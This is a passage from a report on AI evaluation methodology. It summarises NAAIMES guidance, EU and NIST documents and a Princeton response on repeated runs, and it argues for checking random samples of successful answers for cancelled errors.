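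Recent guidance covers much of this list. NAAIMES tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, state its scope, run several trials per item, report uncertainty and record the model version, provider and settings. If a language model grades the answers, they should check a representative sample of its grades against human judgements. The guidance also warns that a provider may serve a copy of a model degraded by compression, for example, and that total scores may not reveal the degradation.

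NAAIMES notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions, and an untested cancellation of errors puts this in doubt. In January 2026, NIST published a draft on automated benchmark tests. Its notice asking for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

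Princeton University's response to that draft makes the most demanding recommendations on repeated runs and changed conditions. Drawing on more than 500 test runs of 14 models, it argues that evaluators should not present a single run as evidence of reliable capability. It recommends running each task several times and varying the wording, data formats and supporting software. It also recommends reporting how serious the failures are, because a rare failure that deletes a database is worse than a frequent one that gets a format wrong. The response warns that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

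Neither NAAIMES nor the Princeton response asks evaluators to report how many correct answers depended on invalid steps, or what happened to each error. Both value transcripts, and the Princeton researchers use them to check whether agents followed rules during a run. But NAAIMES advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed or anomalous runs in particular, and cancelled errors occur in successful runs that may look normal. Evaluators should therefore also check a random sample of ordinary successes. If 300 randomly chosen correct answers contained no cancelled errors, and the checkers would have caught any, cancellation would probably explain less than 1% of the system's successes in the conditions tested.
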